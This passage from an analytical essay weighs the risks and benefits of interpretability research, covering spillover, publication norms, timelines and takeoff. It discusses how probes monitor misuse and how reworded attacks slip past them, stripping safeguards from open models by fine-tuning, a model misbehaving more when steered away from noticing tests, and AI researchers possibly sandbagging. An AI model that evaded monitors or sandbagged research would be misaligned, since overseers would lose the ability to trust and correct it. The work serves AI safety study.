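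These methods depend on having a trusted original, and comparing outputs may work better than comparing internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested 108 models trained to misbehave on a particular task. The right task ranked near the top more often when the suspect model was compared with the original by output probabilities than by internal states. The internal methods put the right task in the top three every time only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which few auditors would have.

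An AI can also read the weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten runs at identifying a small language model that had learned malicious behaviour during its original training. It succeeded in seven runs when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning. AIs could often tell which model was suspicious but not what was wrong with it.

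Companies that let customers fine-tune closed models have another advantage, because they can see the customers' training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), an AI agent given this data and the model before and after fine-tuning caught 56.2% of malicious fine-tuning, with a 1% false alarm rate. None of these methods stops someone who removes the safeguards from their own copy of an open model, since that person has no reason to run an audit.

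An open model therefore needs safeguards that keep working on a computer the attacker controls. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The University of Oxford reports that removing 8–9% of the data produced a model that withstood fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens of the kind of material removed. The researchers chose what to remove with keyword lists and a text classifier, not interpretability. A follow-up by Rathi and Radford, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, did use interpretability. They labeled individual tokens with sparse autoencoders, then used those labels to train classifiers that need less compute. Removing tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep.

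Data filtering doesn't stop an attacker from supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research can serve censors, warns that filtering can also suppress any information a government dislikes. More precise filters would help those governments too, although censorship mostly falls outside the narrow measure of catastrophe.

### The defender's advantage

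Hobbhahn borrowed the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without creating anything dangerous, while making a virus deadlier in order to study it creates a definite danger and may not lead to a defence. He argued that interpretability is more like the vaccine, because it works on models that already exist. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, people can switch the model off at once, whereas using the same knowledge to build a better model takes further work. Hobbhahn was comparing safety with capabilities, but a similar argument applies to attackers.

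A company that runs a closed model holds the weights, sees every query and can keep its detectors secret, while most attackers see only the outputs. The company can also act while a model is working. OpenAI describes a monitoring system in which activation classifiers check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes.

The size of this advantage depends on how many queries an attacker needs. If a probe misses 42.5% of reworded attacks, as in the test on Gemini, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes three attempts has an 81% chance of getting at least one past the probe, while the company has a 92% chance of catching at least one. The attacker will probably succeed if a single answer is enough to do harm. The company will almost certainly notice a plan that takes weeks of queries, but it also has to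 recognise the attacker when they return with a new account.

Defenders can also learn from attackers' repeated attempts. Anthropic (2026) says that sophisticated groups continually test its safeguards, and its recent cases include suspected state-sponsored hackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, then extended its probes to cover warning signs it had found there.

Defenders lose this advantage when attackers have the weights, because whoever runs an open or stolen model sees the queries and decides whether to use a probe. Hossain and colleagues put the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so blocking a kind of misuse on closed models may only delay it. How much defenders can do in those months depends on the speed of takeoff.

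Published tools are equally available to attackers and defenders. *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026) reports that steering reduced the insecure code a model wrote by up to 74%, but notes that an adversary can use the same methods to find and steer a behaviour. Limiting publication could preserve some of the defenders' lead, but it would also hurt the defenders who would have used the work.

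For now, interpretability probably helps defenders more than attackers. Probes let companies affordably check all their traffic, while attackers who hold the weights can already remove most safeguards by fine-tuning. But interpretability adds little harm partly because those safeguards are so weak. If developers found one that withstood fine-tuning, research showing how to remove it would do far more damage than comparable research has done so far.

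## How the choice of topic and of audience changes the balance

Interpretability researchers can shift the balance of benefits and harms by choosing what to study and whom to tell. For example, someone designing a faster network would learn much more from a general theory of how transformers store features than from a probe that detects requests for cyberattacks.

### Targeted and exploratory work

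In targeted work, researchers ask a safety question about a model, such as what it values or whether it is deceiving people. In exploratory work, they try to find out how networks compute, with no particular use in mind.

One participant in the 2023 debate thought that the field did net harm but that targeted work could do good. The participant argued that people who explore without a target find whatever is easiest, so if improving AI is easier than making it safe, most of what they find will help capabilities. The participant compared Anthropic's exploratory research on transformers, which had inspired new architectures, with the work of a small group that studied only models' values and came up with a form of steering.

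Two cases picked after the fact are weak evidence. The second is also less clear than it looks, because another participant recalled that a separate group had reached nearly the same steering technique after exploratory work on a network that played the board game Othello.

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain say they think studying an AI's values is much safer than studying its plans, because developers could use an understanding of its planning to make it plan better. They also consider narrow studies of a single network fairly safe, such as Nanda's analysis of a network that learned modular addition.

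Even targeted work can help capabilities. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Nanda's team explains its move towards targeted work, describes a project where every training example contained a misleading cue. The researchers stopped the model from learning to rely on the cue by removing the unwanted concepts from its activations, without changing the data. The method can keep a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour from misbehaving more widely, but any company with flawed data might want it too.

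The main argument for exploratory work is that people can only target problems they have already thought of. While studying why models make things up, two researchers supervised by Nanda's team came across features that track whether a model knows anything about a given person or thing. Steering with these features made models invent facts when they should have said "I don't know", or answer simple questions with "I don't know".

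Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more important example. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was 0%, but rose to about 8% when researchers steered it away from representing that it was being tested. The steering itself might have made the model behave worse, though Google DeepMind doubts this.

DeepMind uses this case to show the value of targeted work, but says it began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several of the directions they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail. A team that aimed only to stop those mentions might have finished there and missed the more worrying result.

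As a compromise, DeepMind recommends letting researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then making them test what they think they have learned. It also recommends starting with realistic systems instead of toy networks. The aim is to avoid wasted effort, and starting with realistic systems may well increase spillover.

One exploratory project compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This would interest someone trying to build a better reasoning model at least as much as it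 would interest an auditor.

### Four possible audiences

Open publication doesn't prevent spillover or misuse, and nobody can undo it. But it is probably the best protection against false assurance, because outsiders can test a tool and report if it doesn't work. Hobbhahn and Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), add that publishing lets newcomers build on the work and gives researchers a reason to check their results.

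Publishing a test for deception can also create false assurance, because developers can then train against it. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking the test set, and they want researchers to keep some tests in reserve.

Some readers of published interpretability research want it to improve models. Potts, for instance, urges the field to seek methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne still favoured recruiting academics aggressively. The commenter argued that academics would gravitate towards work that helps both safety and capabilities, which would be better than the many capabilities papers they already publish.

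Hobbhahn and Chan recommend choosing the audience for a result according to how much it could help capabilities. The smallest audience is a few trusted people who receive a private document. Next come forums where many readers care about alignment, then public preprints, and finally conferences. A general insight into how networks work would go to the trusted few first. Probes and similar detection methods seem less risky, and one more example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk. Results can also spread from one audience to another, as when a popular Twitter thread brought Nanda's modular-addition work to many academics.

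Sharing riskier results with fewer people reduces spillover from the riskiest ones, and it can keep misusable findings and reserved tests away from people who would exploit them. It mainly disadvantages newcomers and people without connections, who never see the private documents. Withheld results also get less criticism, so mistakes in them last longer.

Apollo Research (2023), Hobbhahn's organisation, adopted a policy of this kind in July 2023. It worried that bad actors might exploit its findings on dangerous capabilities, and that a fundamental insight might speed up AI without a proportional gain in safety. It also tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical.

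Nobody has measured what such policies achieve. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that norms like these could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. Another agreed that the effect could be large but expected the damage to interpretability to outweigh it.

Soares suggests a stricter option in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He would like researchers from many organisations to form a network whose members share freely with one another and commit not to use their insights to advance capabilities. If members kept their word, this would reduce spillover more than graded circulation does and keep new tools from attackers. Its effect on false assurance is mixed, because developers couldn't train against secret tests, but outsiders couldn't check the tests.

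Soares accepts that keeping research private slows it and would hinder the growth of the field, which he considers important. In 2023, he thought the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but would have to go private before it succeeded. A commenter proposed doing this through confidentiality agreements, central lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, but admitted to having no less demanding idea.

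Trust is hard to maintain as a network grows. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. With ten members it is under 10%, but a group that small would lose most of the benefit of collaboration.

Keeping work inside one laboratory makes leaks less likely and denies the results to rivals and attackers. But if that laboratory builds frontier models, the people best placed to use an insight to build a more capable system may be the researchers' own colleagues. One commenter believed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce work that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. Another thought that the team chose its research almost freely and that the company influenced it mostly through hiring and culture. Secrecy also deprives other laboratories of safety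 tools and makes false assurance more likely, because outsiders cannot check the tools.

Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, says that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, to stay ahead of competitors. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports a complaint that this will slow AI progress. For someone worried about spillover, slower progress is an argument for the restrictions. They evidently don't block all interpretability research, since Nanda's team published its new strategy that December and says it has a lot of autonomy.

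### Positions in 2023 and since

Hobbhahn and Chan published the views of five researchers alongside their own. Richard Ngo thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research was straightforwardly good, and he considered objections to it a low priority. Nanda was nearly as favourable. He wanted a large, thriving field that valued scientific understanding over better benchmark scores, and he thought that worrying about indirect effects on capabilities would paralyse people.

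Stephen Casper doubted that the research would matter much either way, especially if timelines were short. He also argued that it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish, and that people who do risky work shouldn't stand to profit from it. Nanda agreed that the choice of research matters more than the choice of audience.

Lucius Bushnaq was the most worried about the consequences of success. He thought that reliably detecting deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build far better models. He therefore wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they had anything to hide. Soares said that if he had magic powers of coordination, he would create a large community closed to the outside world.

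In January 2025, Bushnaq, Casper and Nanda all signed the public research agenda by Sharkey and colleagues. Bushnaq had not necessarily changed his mind, because his concern was about solving open problems and an agenda lists them. His signature suggests that two years later he still saw more to gain from openness at that stage.

Nanda has since moved towards targeted work, and told the career advice group 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". His team changed direction because progress on reverse-engineering networks had been disappointing and powerful AI might arrive soon. Fear of spillover wasn't one of the main reasons.

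Ngo, by contrast, argues in *Defining alignment research* for supporting research that helps people understand deep learning in a principled way. Replying to Google DeepMind in December 2025, he objected that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. He named interpretability as one of only about two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He argued that researchers' work can be robustly positive only if they are attempting something principled.

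Rohin Shah disagreed because he thought that almost any part of AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, including the more scientific parts, though he accepted that those are less likely to do harm. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity may have produced powerful AI. Ngo answered that AI researchers had once tried to understand cognition, and that deep learning succeeded when the field put this aside to improve its scores. His answer fits the history of scaling better than it fits H3, whose designers drew on an attempt to understand transformers.

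### Tools that improve through use

1a3orn, a commenter on Soares's essay, thinks of interpretability as a technology, whereas people who favour secrecy often think of it as a search for a few big insights that a small group could find and keep. Cars, guns and deep learning libraries became good through thousands of small improvements by the people who used them. If interpretability tools develop the same way, secrecy would delay the safety benefit more than anything else. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years' time if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

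Wide use of interpretability might also change what people expect of developers. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah, a pioneer of the field, compares today's developers to people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood, and who don't know what to worry about when somebody builds a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so. If it became normal for developers to partly understand their models, the remaining gaps might alarm people in the same way. This alarm would counteract false assurance, although the new norm could also lead people to treat a superficial check as a real one.

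Probes have improved without much public tinkering, because Google and Anthropic could test them on their own traffic. Most groups outside the large companies can't do that, so they depend more on published tools. The case for openness is strongest for detection tools, which improve with use and reveal little about how to design a better network. Researchers could publish such a tool but withhold some of the examples they use to check whether a model has learned to evade it. A theory of how networks compute is harder to publish safely, and a small group might be able to develop it in private.

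### Knowing in advance

Selecting topics or audiences depends on predicting which results will help capabilities. Suppose 10 of 1,000 results would do so if published, and each of the other 990 would do 1 unit of good. Reviewers withhold 6 of the 10, but also 99 of the harmless ones. If withheld results do no good, this is better than publishing everything only when each harmful result does more than 16.5 units of harm. Reviewers who chose at random would withhold about 1 of the 10 along with 99 harmless ones, which is better than publishing everything only above about 99 units, and at that level of harm publishing nothing would be better still.

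In 2023, researchers disagreed even about superposition, one of the field's central topics. One mostly expected a solution to do net harm, while Nanda thought the topic well worth the risk. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that much depends on what the solution looks like. A way of listing a network's features would probably help capabilities less than a fundamental insight into transformers would, but researchers don't know at the start which they will find.

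A commenter on their post went further and described all of this knowledge as "one tech tree". The commenter doubted that a theory of neural networks would divide into a part for capability and a part for control, any more than quantum mechanics divides into parts for bombs and reactors. Some insights might favour capability or control, but people would often find out which only years after publication.

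Nanda's analysis of modular addition shows how hard this is to judge. Mckernon and Shovelain gave it as an example of fairly safe research, and Nanda himself wrote that he would be pretty surprised if it were directly useful for capabilities. A reviewer in 2023 would therefore have had good reason to approve its publication. Yet Poli and colleagues, who designed Hyena, cited it next to the induction-heads paper among the research that had inspired them. They may have taken little from it, since the tests they describe owe more to induction heads.

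## Short and long timelines

People who check AI models and people who build them can both use published interpretability research, and a longer timeline gives them more years to do so. Whether those extra years make the research more or less beneficial depends on which group gains more from them and on how neural networks and AI companies change in the meantime.

### What changes with more time

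More time should make the tools better, although progress has been uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, recounts that researchers were optimistic in 2023, when they learned to read features from combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025 they were confused again. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no connection to religion. A field with twenty years would have time to recover from several setbacks like this, but a single one could use up a two-year timeline.

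Longer timelines also allow more changes of architecture, which lower the benefit of today's research. In the earlier illustration, about half its value was left after three generations. Because this loss depends on the number of generations rather than years, tools would lose far more value in two years during which AI systems designed several replacements for the transformer than in a decade during which everyone kept it. A change of architecture can't by itself make the research harmful, because a tool that no longer works does no damage unless someone still trusts it.

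Capability spillover grows with time because people have longer to build on an insight. For example, more than three years passed between Anthropic's paper on induction heads and IBM's and Nvidia's models with Mamba layers. If powerful AI had arrived in 2023, the paper would have had almost no effect on it. Spillover may also grow as models become more expensive to train. One commenter on Soares's essay about the dangers of successful interpretability research argued that most improvements have come from trying changes to an architecture and keeping what worked, but that developers may look to interpretability for ideas as such trials become more expensive.

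However, each month of acceleration does less harm when there are more months left. An insight that brings powerful AI forward by 1.9 months, as estimated for Hyena, shortens a two-year timeline by 8% but a twenty-year one by less than 1%. On a longer timeline, other people also have more time to make the same discovery independently, after which the original paper no longer makes a difference. So spillover probably rises with the length of the timeline, but the harm rises more slowly and may eventually fall.

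The effect on false assurance is less certain. Developers who expect decades of further work may be more willing to hold back a model they have doubts about. A clean audit is then more likely to change their decision, and auditing does harm if it passes more unsafe models than they would have released without it. Better tools would pass fewer, so the result depends on whether developers' caution grows faster than the tools improve. On a short timeline, developers may not wait for the audit. Anthropic warned in *Previous goals*, an archive of its past safety targets, that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished by the release date.

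How close the race is may matter more than how many years remain before powerful AI. Amodei argues that if democracies had a one- or two-year lead over China, they could spend part of it making interpretability more reliable before building truly powerful AI. If the US and China reached that point at the same time, he thinks any slowdown would be essentially impossible. A close race in 2045 could therefore leave as little time for this work as one in 2027.

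Timelines have little effect on misuse until developers invent safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, which they are more likely to do over decades than within a year or two.

### Whether solving superposition is better sooner

A commenter in the 2023 discussion of H3 expected that solving superposition, which would let researchers separate a network's overlapping features, would have many safety benefits in the short term but do more harm than good overall. On this view, a solution is better the sooner powerful AI arrives, and net negative if powerful AI is far off.

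This makes sense if the benefit comes early and then stops growing, while the harm starts late and keeps growing. Suppose a solution does 6 units of good at once because auditors can read more of each model. Designers need three years to use it, and after that it does 1 unit of harm per year. If powerful AI arrives after T years, and T is more than 3, the net effect is

6 − (T − 3) = 9 − T

The solution does net good if powerful AI arrives within nine years and net harm if it arrives later.

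Work on induction heads was slow to reach commercial models, which supports the idea that the harm starts late. The evidence for an early benefit is weaker. Sparse autoencoders partially solve superposition, but after several years they still mostly fail to beat simple probes on practical tasks. If a full solution took as long to become useful, a short timeline would remove most of the benefit along with the harm.

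It is also unclear why the benefit should stop growing. If auditors kept building on the solution and gained 1 unit of safety each year after the third, these gains would cancel the losses, and the net effect would stay at +6 on any longer timeline. The commenter expected capabilities to outpace safety, but the many people working on capabilities might well find the improvement without help.

The commenter had a similar worry about research that locates optimization algorithms inside networks, meaning computations a network uses to search for a good answer. Such research might help capabilities enormously, but it might also be necessary for alignment, so the commenter preferred to restrict it to safety teams at the leading laboratories and a trusted group outside them. Even if the superposition claim holds for openly published research, then, it may not hold for results that few people see.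 It also barely applies to a probe for one kind of misuse, because designers would learn little from the probe however long they studied it.

### A dangerous middle

If Soares is right that serious capability improvements will come before the safety benefit, the harm is greatest when powerful AI arrives after those improvements but before that benefit. The superposition claim instead implies that the harm is greatest on the longest timelines.

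A simple model shows who should worry most. Suppose the dangerous discoveries come after 5 years and the life-saving ones after 12, and that powerful AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a probability q of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives between the two dates is

(1 − q)⁵ − (1 − q)¹²

If q is 40%, the chance is only 8%, because powerful AI probably arrives before the dangerous discoveries. If q is 2%, the chance is 12%, because it probably arrives after the life-saving ones. If q is 10%, the chance is 31%. Someone who accepts Soares's argument should therefore worry most if they expect a medium-length timeline.

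Soares calls interpretability some of the best research that many people can work on in small steps, and he didn't conclude that they should stop. He thinks it is much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities work. If the field went private in time, as he recommends, the dangerous middle could be fairly safe.

The argument is weaker if partial understanding already helps. Neel Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of being hugely important, and now thinks it has a high chance of being moderately important. He expects even incomplete understanding to help people evaluate models, monitor them and investigate incidents. If he is right, the field doesn't have to go through a long period in which it does only harm.

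The field may also be less likely to make the discoveries that Soares feared. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025. Researchers who look for quick safety applications are less likely to stumble on a general theory of how networks compute, or to reach the deep understanding that was supposed to justify the risk.

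Some commenters on Soares's essay doubted that safety and capability could come in a neat order. One argued that effective alignment research is almost by definition capability research, because the ability to steer a powerful AI is itself a powerful capability. Another comment expressed hope that alignment work would help aligned systems progress faster than unaligned ones. In that case, the early discoveries might reduce the risk, but people who set out to make AI safe could end up leading the race to build it.

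### Amodei's race

Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". In 2025 he estimated that a dependable scan of AI models would arrive between 2030 and 2035 and that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so powerful AI may well come first. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Published results are still far from the 2027 goal, since even the best hidden-objective audit without training data usually failed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a more modest target for October that included using interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that added meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods. It was only moderately confident of achieving the interpretability part, but highly confident of achieving the rest.

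Anthropic retired the target on October 19. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and all recent system cards included evidence from it. It had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. The company didn't say how often interpretability had found something that behavioural tests missed, so it is hard to tell how much closer the 2027 goal is.

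Meanwhile, models have become harder to monitor without interpretability tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that read activations therefore have to reveal more just for people to understand a model as well as they did before.

In a race, one can compare the benefit of research directly with its spillover. Suppose a year of work brings a reliable scan forward by six months and powerful AI forward by two weeks. If powerful AI was going to arrive three years before the scan, the work narrows the gap by about five and a half months, but powerful AI still arrives about two and a half years first. The work then helps only if partial tools are useful, and otherwise its main effect is that powerful AI arrives two weeks sooner.

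Some people think interpretability has a better chance under short timelines than the few years available would suggest. If timelines are short because AI systems automate AI research, those systems could also do decades' worth of interpretability research in months. Interpretability might even be easier to automate than other AI research, because it depends less on hardware.

Others replied that only the AI systems would get those decades. Humans would struggle to follow the work and might have to rely on the AIs' own advice about it. The systems might also be misaligned by the time they are good enough to help, and deliberately do poor work. It is unclear how much today's research would help. Capable systems might quickly rediscover it, but people may need it to choose the right questions and check the answers. One participant guessed that research that depends entirely on such a speed-up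 deserves about a third as much priority if timelines are under three years as it does if they are over ten.

### Too little time to matter

Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability research would matter much either way on short timelines. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he gave short timelines as the first of three reasons for putting less emphasis on exploratory work. He accepted that engineers benefit from such work, even if indirectly.

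This is plausible for exploratory research, because a short timeline leaves little time for auditors or designers to turn a theory into something useful. It is less convincing for probes, since companies already use them to catch misuse. It also doesn't apply to false assurance, which requires only one misleading audit and one bad release decision. On a very short timeline, false assurance may be the main way interpretability research could do serious harm.

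### Current forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define powerful AI differently. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. With such a system, a company would rather have AI alone do its research than the world's best human researchers without AI. In July, the forecasts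 on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. These dates are for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and they assume that this happens before 2100.

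The biggest influence on the November update was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures predate the report, so they may have changed since.

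Not everyone accepts 2027 as the most likely date. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is somewhat less than 50% likely in 2027. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete. He adds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predicted. But a system could speed up research without completing long tasks alone, so METR's and Naam's measurements could both be correct.

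### Which arguments hold across the forecasts

If powerful AI arrives in 2027, a new insight will have little time to spread as induction heads did, and by then the field probably won't have made the dangerous discoveries Soares warns about. Most of interpretability's effect would come from tools that already exist or are nearly ready. Casper's doubts about exploratory work are strongest in this scenario, though they would be weaker if AI systems could finish that work quickly.

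The early 2030s are the hardest case. Soares's argument is strongest here because designers would have enough time to build on a general theory, but auditors might not have enough time to get a reliable scan from it. Amodei's scan might arrive just in time or just too late, and a small amount of spillover could determine which.

If powerful AI arrives around 2050, a scan ready by 2035 would be well in time, even if researchers later had to rebuild parts of it for new architectures. The superposition claim implies the most harm on this timeline, but capability researchers would have 24 years to make the discovery themselves, so it is hard to believe they would need a 2026 interpretability paper to make it.

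Amodei's point that partial progress helps holds for all of these dates, provided people know how much a tool misses. It supports building detectors more than looking for a general theory, because a detector can be useful within months. The value of a general theory depends much more on when powerful AI arrives. Someone could reasonably think such a theory harmful if they expect powerful AI in the early 2030s, and beneficial if they expect it in 2050.

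Mowshowitz advises against any plan that only works if powerful AI arrives after 2027, and equally against any plan with no fallback if it arrives that late. Anthropic's interpretability team has partly hedged in this way. It now concentrates on monitoring and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, but still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

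## Fast and slow takeoff

Two people who both expect human-level AI in 2030 can still disagree about how fast AI will improve after that. One might expect it to become far more capable within three months, and the other within five years. Interpretability researchers have the same amount of time before 2030 either way, so takeoff speed matters only because it affects what happens to their work afterwards.

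### Finding out that an audit was wrong

Suppose an audit passes a dangerous model, and each month there is a 5% chance that something exposes the mistake, such as an incident or a better tool. The chance of discovery is 14% within three months and 84% within three years. In a slow takeoff, the developer can withdraw the model after the discovery, and auditors can learn what they missed before they examine the next one. In a fast takeoff, the model may have helped to build several successors before anyone discovers the mistake.

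Extra time helps less if the model behaves well while it waits for an opportunity. A 0.5% monthly chance of discovery would add up to only 17% over three years. Years of uneventful releases might also lead people to trust audits more than they should.

People already check only a tiny part of the research AI agents do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any given time. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to humans. If the agents did ten times as much work and the number of human reviewers stayed the same, finding mistakes would depend even more on automated monitors.

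Takeoff speed also affects how willing developers are to wait. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rapid acceleration could turn small differences in developers' technical skill into large differences in power. A developer who expects this has more to lose by holding a model back for a month, and is more likely to release it whatever an audit finds. A clean audit would then change fewer decisions, though a wrong decision would be harder to reverse.

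### Keeping the tools working

After Mamba appeared, researchers took about four months to try three transformer interpretability methods on it. At that pace, a three-month takeoff would end before they finished. AI systems that worked ten times as fast could finish in about 12 days, but if they also designed new architectures ten times as fast, interpretability tools would become outdated sooner. The tools would fall further behind only if AI sped up designing new architectures more than it sped up adapting the tools to them.

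Some evidence suggests AI could do the adapting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Adapting a method to a new kind of network is harder, but it also starts with reproducing the original results.

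A fast takeoff may also change architectures less than expected. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to evaluate. An early burst of progress could therefore leave the transformer in place, and most interpretability tools would still work.

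### How spillover compounds

When AI does part of AI research, an improvement in AI also speeds up the search for the next improvement. Suppose each unit of gain yields a further fraction f of a unit, which yields f² in turn, and so on. If f is below 1, the total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + ... = 1/(1 − f)

One unit grows to 1.25 units if f is 0.2 and to 5 if f is 0.8. If f is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

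An insight from an interpretability paper therefore adds four times as much capability when f is 0.8 as when it is 0.2. But feedback multiplies insights from other research by the same factor. Suppose ordinary research produces 10 units a year before feedback, and the paper adds 1 unit. Without feedback, the paper brings powerful AI forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If f is 0.8, the paper adds 5 units and ordinary research adds 50 a year, so the paper still brings powerful AI forward by about five weeks.

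But those five weeks matter more in a fast takeoff. A takeoff that requires 100 units would last ten years without feedback and two years with it, so the paper would use up 1% of the available time in the slower case and 5% in the faster one.

The formula gives the size of the total gain but not how long it takes to arrive. If f is 0.8, about 11 rounds of improvement produce 90% of the gain. Those rounds take nearly three years if each lasts three months, and less than three months if each lasts a week. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that each further improvement can require more work even while progress accelerates, because more contributors can work in parallel.

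### What attackers gain from a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff gives attackers longer to use published interpretability tools, which is the clearest way it makes interpretability research look worse. If open models are six months behind the best closed ones, a three-month takeoff ends before anyone can download models as capable as those developed during it, while a five-year takeoff gives attackers four and a half years with such models.

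The harm will probably stay small unless developers find safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. If they do, attackers would have years to look for a way around them, but defenders would have the same years to repair weaknesses.

In a fast takeoff, AI improves much more in six months, so defenders who are six months ahead could have far better AI than attackers. They would have to use it for defence quickly and keep anyone from stealing it.

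### Letting AI do the research

In a fast takeoff, interpretability may keep up only if AI does most of the research. The best evidence that AI can do safety research comes from a related field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

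Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the fault, measuring how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

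share achieved = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The program scored each method by the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on the tests. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers, so a zero on any test made the whole score zero. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third scored zero, while an ordinary average would have given it 53%. This kept agents from doing well by concentrating on one easy test. The program also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

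For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and for each of these the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so its score exaggerates its quality. If 150 equally good methods received slightly random scores, the highest score would typically overstate that method's true quality by more than twice the usual error.

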